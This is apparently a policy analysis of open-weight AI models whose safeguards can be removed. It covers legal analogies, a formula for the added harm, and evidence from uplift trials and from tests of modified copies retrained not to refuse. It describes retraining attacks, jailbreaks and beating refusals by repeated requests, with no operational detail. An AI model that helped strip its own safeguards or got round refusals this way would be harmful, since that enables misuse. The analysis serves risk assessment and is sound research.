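People who remove safeguards will rarely have a developer's duties under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ limit, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, far more than it takes to retrain a model not to refuse requests. The threshold keeps these duties off small companies that adapt models for legitimate purposes, but it leaves the original developer responsible for anticipating what others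 will do. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a modified copy to commit a crime.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government had not decided by August 2026 how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or other means, and so must have found the risks of releases such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts fear of dissidents would change this, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

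### Weak locks in copyright law

In copyright law, a safeguard can matter even when it is easy to defeat. Since 1998, US law has prohibited getting around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools made for that purpose. The hacker magazine in the DVD case argued that the scrambling did not effectively control access because its cipher was weak, with a key of only 40 bits.

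The District Court rejected this argument. Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to use information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to gain access to the work. DVD scrambling qualified because it required a licensed key, and the key's length did not matter. If the law protected only measures that nobody could defeat, it would apply only where it was not needed. A federal court in California reached the same result in *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004). When the maker of a DVD-copying program pointed out that the keys were widely available online, the court replied that a deadbolt is still a lock even if people can buy skeleton keys.

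An appeals court limited what counts as an access control in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). A printer company used an authentication code to stop customers from fitting rival toner cartridges, and claimed that the code controlled access to the printer's software. The court disagreed because anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly. It compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

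Existing copyright law probably does not prohibit removing refusals from an open-weight model, because the refusals do not block access to the weights, which the developer has already given to the downloader. In this respect, refusals are more like Lexmark's code than DVD scrambling.

A legislature could still borrow the approach of copyright law, which lets studios keep selling weakly protected discs and penalises those who distribute the means of breaking the protection. A similar law for AI might penalise people who knowingly distribute modified copies of a model for criminal use, while leaving the original developer free to publish. It would have to distinguish these distributors from researchers and from people who just want fewer refusals. It would also be no better than the DVD ruling at recovering copies already in circulation.

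### Removability as a legal test

Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing governance was not equipped for models whose safeguards people can bypass through retraining or jailbreaking. EU rules already partly addressed the problem. The introductory text of the AI Act lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, alongside a model's abilities, reach and access to tools. Under the code of practice, developers are therefore expected to consider retraining attacks. But removable safeguards are not enough on their own to give a model systemic risk.

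California came close to adopting a more direct rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks from later modifications, including those made by other people. Even that bill addressed modifications that could contribute to catastrophic harm, not every loss of a safeguard.

The US government has made safeguards a condition of access to a hosted model. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5 in June 2026, the letter said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, Reddie reports. The January 2025 rule was based on the amount of training and whether the weights were public, not on safeguards. The House chairs' proposed ban on contractors depends on a model's country of origin.

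None of these rules restricts a model just because its safeguards can be removed, possibly because that test would not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The EU's approach is more workable because it uses removability to decide how much a safeguard counts in a developer's risk assessment. Regulators then need to know what the model can do without the safeguard.

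## Tests that would show whether removability matters

Besides what a model can do without its safeguards, a regulator needs to know how many people attempt the harm, how many of them can get a modified copy, and how well they would do with the original model or something else. One formula combines these numbers, although some are much easier to measure than others.

### The quantity to measure

The first step is to divide the possible adversaries into groups, such as novices and criminal gangs, whose members have roughly similar chances of success. For each group i, the number of successful attacks that removability adds is

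nᵢ × rᵢ × [max(sᵢ, aᵢ) − max(gᵢ, aᵢ)].

- n is the number of attempts the group makes in a given period.
- r is the chance that someone making an attempt can obtain a modified copy.
- s is the success rate with a modified copy.
- g is the success rate with the guarded model, which is the published model with its safeguards in place.
- a is the success rate with the best alternative, such as another model, a search engine or an ordinary hacking tool.

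The maxima are there because people choose the tool that works best. Someone with a modified copy chooses between it and the best alternative, while someone without a copy chooses between the guarded model and that alternative. The total harm is the sum of each group's result multiplied by the average damage per success.

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts, with r = 0.9, s = 0.013 and g = a = 0.010. Removability then adds 1,000 × 0.9 × (0.013 − 0.010) = 2.7 successes. If an existing model gives novices a success rate of 0.013, both maxima equal 0.013 and removability adds no successes.

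The result is also zero if nobody makes an attempt, if nobody can get a copy, or if the safeguards make no difference to success, so that s = g. The last case is easy to overlook, but Kimi K3 came close to it in hacking. The release itself could still do harm. The total number of successes that a release adds is

n × [max(g, a) − a] + n × r × [max(s, a) − max(g, a)],

where the first part comes from the guarded model and the second from removability. If s and g are both 0.013 and a is 0.010, the release adds three successes per 1,000 attempts, and removability accounts for none of them.

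Like the baseline for marginal risk, *a* depends on who is deciding. A single developer should include everything that will be available anyway, including modified copies of rival models. A government considering a rule for all developers should leave out the future models that the rule would keep private.

### What a modified copy can do

A developer can estimate s before release by attacking its own model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the modified copies, which the company kept private. One copy was changed only so that it no longer refused requests. Others also had extra training to make them as good as possible at biology or hacking. The researchers assumed an adversary who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train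 such a model from scratch.

They compared the copies with the original, with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most help a jailbreaker might get from it.

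The copy without refusals complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The copy with extra biology training beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, though mostly by small margins. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

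One of the biology tests shows why s needs to be compared with a as well as g. It consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the estimated expert level of 20%. The three rival open-weight models scored about the same as the modified copy once the testers had got past their refusals. Removability therefore added roughly nothing on this test, because a was about as high as s, even though s was far above g.

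The original model never refused during the hacking tests, so there was hardly anything to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer might accept that many failures, but on a live network those failures would probably expose the attacker.

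OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either area. It also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI then published the weights.

The researchers probably underestimated a, making gpt-oss look more important than it was, because they did not give the rival models the same extra training. They may also have underestimated s, which would have the opposite effect, because they had little training data for some skills and used simple tools. The scores are out of date, since open-weight models have become much better at hacking. But the method is still good because it tests the version of the model that a capable adversary would use.

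### What people could use instead

Estimating *a* requires testing the alternatives under the same conditions. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it showed that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute made a broader comparison to reach its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second kind was a simulated attack on a network. In the main simulation, which the institute ran ten times per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had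 not been among the best at hacking. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The value of a depends on what an attacker can get from a hosted model before its provider intervenes. The institute compared what the models can do, so the gap in months does not by itself give a value for a. If Anthropic's safeguards stop most criminals from using Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 gives those criminals something new, even though an equally capable model has existed for four months. GLM-5.2 adds little except privacy and a lower price if the safeguards stop hardly anyone.

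One biology study suggests that hosted safeguards posed little obstacle in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models, most of them hosted, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. Providers have since strengthened their safeguards, so the figure may be lower now. Stronger safeguards on hosted models also lower a, which makes a modified copy more valuable to an attacker.

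The open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with the institute's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to try a few more times. For hacking with these models, g is therefore close to s.

### Trials with people

The tests so far measured models working alone, but s, g and a are success rates for people using models. The most direct way to measure these rates is a randomised trial, in which participants are assigned tools at random.

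Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus.

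Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even this could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models slightly reducing a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

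The effect was much clearer on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with models even beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The effect may have been less clear in the laboratory partly because the work there requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

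Neither trial compared a modified copy with a guarded model, but such trials can still set an upper limit on how much removing safeguards raises the success rate. The internet is one of the alternatives, so a is at least as high as the success rate with the internet alone. Removing the safeguards therefore cannot add more than the unguarded model adds over the internet alone. If the unguarded model adds little, there is no need to measure how well the refusals work.

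A trial by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights came closer to comparing s with g. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had only a search engine, some had a pre-release model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

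The share of cases in which the experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level ranged from 19% for biology to 69% for chemistry. But the model improved the plans enough to meet the researchers' threshold only for radiological weapons. When the developers added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Safeguards can evidently remove a measurable benefit to attackers. However, these safeguards combined extra training with a content filter outside the model, which would not protect downloaded weights, and Gupta and colleagues report only the combined effect.

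Open-weight developers have begun to run trials too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the K3 group's points.

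Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no group without a model. It also compared one guarded model with another. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The two models scored almost the same on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, though K3 did better on some other biology tests. Beam's users may therefore have done worse partly because Beam refused to help them. If so, the trial is weak evidence of how they would have done with a modified copy.

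The refusal rate is a poor substitute for the trial when estimating g, because attackers can repeat their requests. If a model refuses 90% of requests and each refusal is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, adds that the refusal rate does not measure how much useful information remains in the answers a model does give. Mahato tried using other models to judge this automatically, but none met the standards set in advance.

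The formula also includes groups other than novices. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A specialist who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing to s − a, but one stuck on a single step might add a lot. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts now, because these trials will be much harder to design.

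### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss real differences. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The number of people they need in each group is then approximately

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. To tell 10% from 20%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 people per group. A trial that compares a modified copy, the guarded model and the best alternative would need about 600 in all.

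The laboratory trial had about 76 people per group, which would have been enough if the success rates had been 18.8% and 40.4%, as its planners expected. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, and detecting even a doubling of that would take about 320 people per group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 outside forecasters and specialists, who were also too optimistic, expecting 12% and 27%.

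Differences between groups are even harder to detect when success is rarer. In the worked example, the success rates were 1.0% and 1.3%. Telling these apart would take about 20,000 people per group, too many to recruit for an eight-week laboratory course. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by grading partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

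Small gains on individual steps can compound. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a model raises the chance of completing each from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all five then rises from 1.0% to 3.1%. But if almost nobody completes one of the steps and the model cannot help with it, the overall chance stays close to zero.

### Counting attempts and copies

Capability tests and trials cannot measure n or r, which depend on what people do outside the laboratory. Incident reports are one source, but most record successful attacks rather than attempts. To help estimate n or r, a report would have to identify the model, establish whether it was a modified copy, and record what else the offender had tried.

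The House committee chairs' account of the break-ins at South Korean banks is evidence that criminals use open-weight models. Like most such accounts, it does not establish whether the attacker needed a copy without safeguards or whether another model would have worked as well.

Incident reports tend to overrepresent hosted models. A provider can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a modified copy on a private computer. Investigators can partly correct for this by examining seized machines. Researchers could also ask convicted offenders which tools they preferred and what they did when one stopped working, although offenders who get caught may be less skilled than those who don't.

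The thousands of modified copies on Hugging Face give a rough indication of r. It is probably close to 1 for people who know what to look for and can run the model. It will be lower for people who don't know such copies exist, or who have only a laptop when the model needs a rack of servers. Researchers could measure r by asking volunteers of different skill levels to find and run a copy within a day and counting how many succeed.

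When a website removes a popular modified copy of a model, researchers could also check whether the related crimes become less common. A lasting fall would suggest that offenders depended on that copy, while no change would suggest that they had other copies or equally good tools. Researchers might learn which from interviews.

The release may also increase n, the number of attempts, because some people may attempt a crime only because a model can help them. If modified copies lead 100 more novices to try, each with a success rate of 0.013, they add 1.3 successes to the 2.7 in the worked example. The formula omits these successes because it treats n as fixed, so researchers should estimate them separately.

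### Borrowing from jailbreak scores

Companies that host models face a similar measurement problem when someone reports a jailbreak. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating a jailbreak's severity from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The scale covers only hacking and combines four criteria, some of which apply more than others to modified copies.

| Criterion | What it measures for a jailbreak | How it applies to a modified copy |
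|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Applies directly, as the bracket in the formula |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | Applies, but most copies would score high because they refuse so little |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Applies in part: one person prepares the copy, but each user still has to run it |
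| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Becomes r, the chance of obtaining a copy |

Capability gain is the most useful of these for open weights. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, Anthropic rates it 0 without considering the other criteria, just as the formula gives zero when s is no higher than a. But Anthropic looks mainly for help that would be valuable to experts. In biology, a model that helped only novices could still be very dangerous, and that is a reason to score novices and experts separately.

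Modified copies differ little in breadth unless a developer has filtered the training data. A copy with no knowledge of virology, for example, is narrower than one that can help with everything. Discoverability also matters differently, because a modified copy keeps working after it becomes public. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a score when a fix is unlikely soon, which would nearly always be the case for open weights.

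Anthropic adds the scores for the four criteria, while the formula multiplies its terms. Adding makes sense for deciding which repairs are urgent, since a serious jailbreak known to only one trusted researcher still deserves attention because someone else may find it. Multiplying is better for estimating harm, because a copy that nobody can obtain does no damage. The scale also has no equivalent of n, so even a critical score does not predict how many attacks will follow.

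### What the results would mean for a restriction

Researchers and regulators should agree on what would count as a worrying result before they see the data. Otherwise each side can choose the interpretation it prefers.

| Finding | What it means for restricting the weights |
|---|---|
| s is well above both g and a, and copies are easy to get | Favours a restriction or a delay |
| a is about as high as s | Counts against restricting this model alone |
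| g is about as high as s, and both are above a | Removability is not the reason to restrict, but the model's ability may be |
| Offenders often use modified copies after failing with other tools | Favours a restriction |
| Offenders who lose access to a copy soon do as well with something else | Counts against a restriction |

The size of the difference matters as well as its direction. In the worked example, 2.7 extra successes at $10,000 each would cost $27,000, which could not justify withholding a valuable model. At $100 million each, they would cost $270 million, but the restriction would still be justified only if it prevented enough of that harm to outweigh the benefits lost.

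Gupta and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance, which is good practice, but their choice shows how difficult it is to set one. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. The estimated chance of mass casualties runs from 0 to 100%, so it had to rise by at least ten percentage points. An increase from 2% to 11% would not have counted, although few governments would regard it as minor. Thresholds should be lower where a success would do more damage.

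A decision rule should also account for uncertainty. A trial supports a restriction if the whole range of plausible values lies above the threshold, and counts against one if the whole range lies below it. The laboratory trial's interval ended at 2.62, so its result would count against a restriction if the threshold were a threefold increase, but would be inconclusive if the threshold were 1.5. If the result is inconclusive, the rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof, since a trial too small to detect an effect should not count as evidence of safety.

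A short delay is easiest to justify when the result is unclear, the possible damage is severe and a larger trial is already under way.

### How the measurements can mislead

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them. Reflection AI warns that better supporting software could raise Beam's hacking scores considerably. Allowing repeated attempts can also raise scores. On ten biology design tasks, Beam averaged 27.9%, but it scored 51.6% when the graders counted only the best of three attempts at each task.

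People can also be the limiting factor. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. As people learn to use models well, s may rise without any change to the weights, but a may rise too because the same skills help with other models. Under-elicitation distorts the result most when testers work harder on one model than on its alternatives.

Most trials use harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and success on a substitute may not mean success on the real task. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, in the laboratory trial, models made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

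Substitute tasks make removability hard to measure. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless task, so a trial using one would find that g equals s, however well the refusals work on dangerous requests. Only one of OpenAI's four biology tests provoked many refusals from gpt-oss. Researchers might solve this by training a model to refuse a harmless topic, such as brewing, and comparing people who use it with people who use a copy without that refusal. This would show how much refusals hold people back, though people planning a crime may be more persistent than volunteers.

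Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to test for. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, that r is 0.9, and that a modified copy raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Removability then adds 0.009 successful attacks a year, or about one every 111 years. The chance that no such additional attack happens in the next ten years is 91%, so a decade without one would provide almost no reassurance. If each attack killed a million people, removability would still add an expected 9,000 deaths a year.

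Trials cannot rule out very small risks. If none of 200 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To assess such risks, regulators have to combine measurements of individual steps with expert judgement about the rest, and the answer will depend heavily on that judgement.

Finally, the alternatives change after release. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but *a* has risen.

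If a rises after a release, the release does less further harm, but the harm already done remains. If novices make 1,000 attempts a year and an equally capable rival appears after six months, the release in the worked example adds 1.35 successes over the first year instead of 2.7. The added harm can also grow if new software makes an old model more capable, which raises s, or if better safeguards on hosted models lower a.

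Researchers have trouble keeping up with these changes. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared too late for SecureBio's comparison with gpt-oss, and the results of the laboratory trial held in summer 2025 did not come out until February 2026. GovAI suggests running new trials about every six months to check whether faster tests still predict what people can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. Once weights are public, defenders can still use new tests to see which repairs have become urgent, and the next developer can use them to estimate the value of *a* more accurately.
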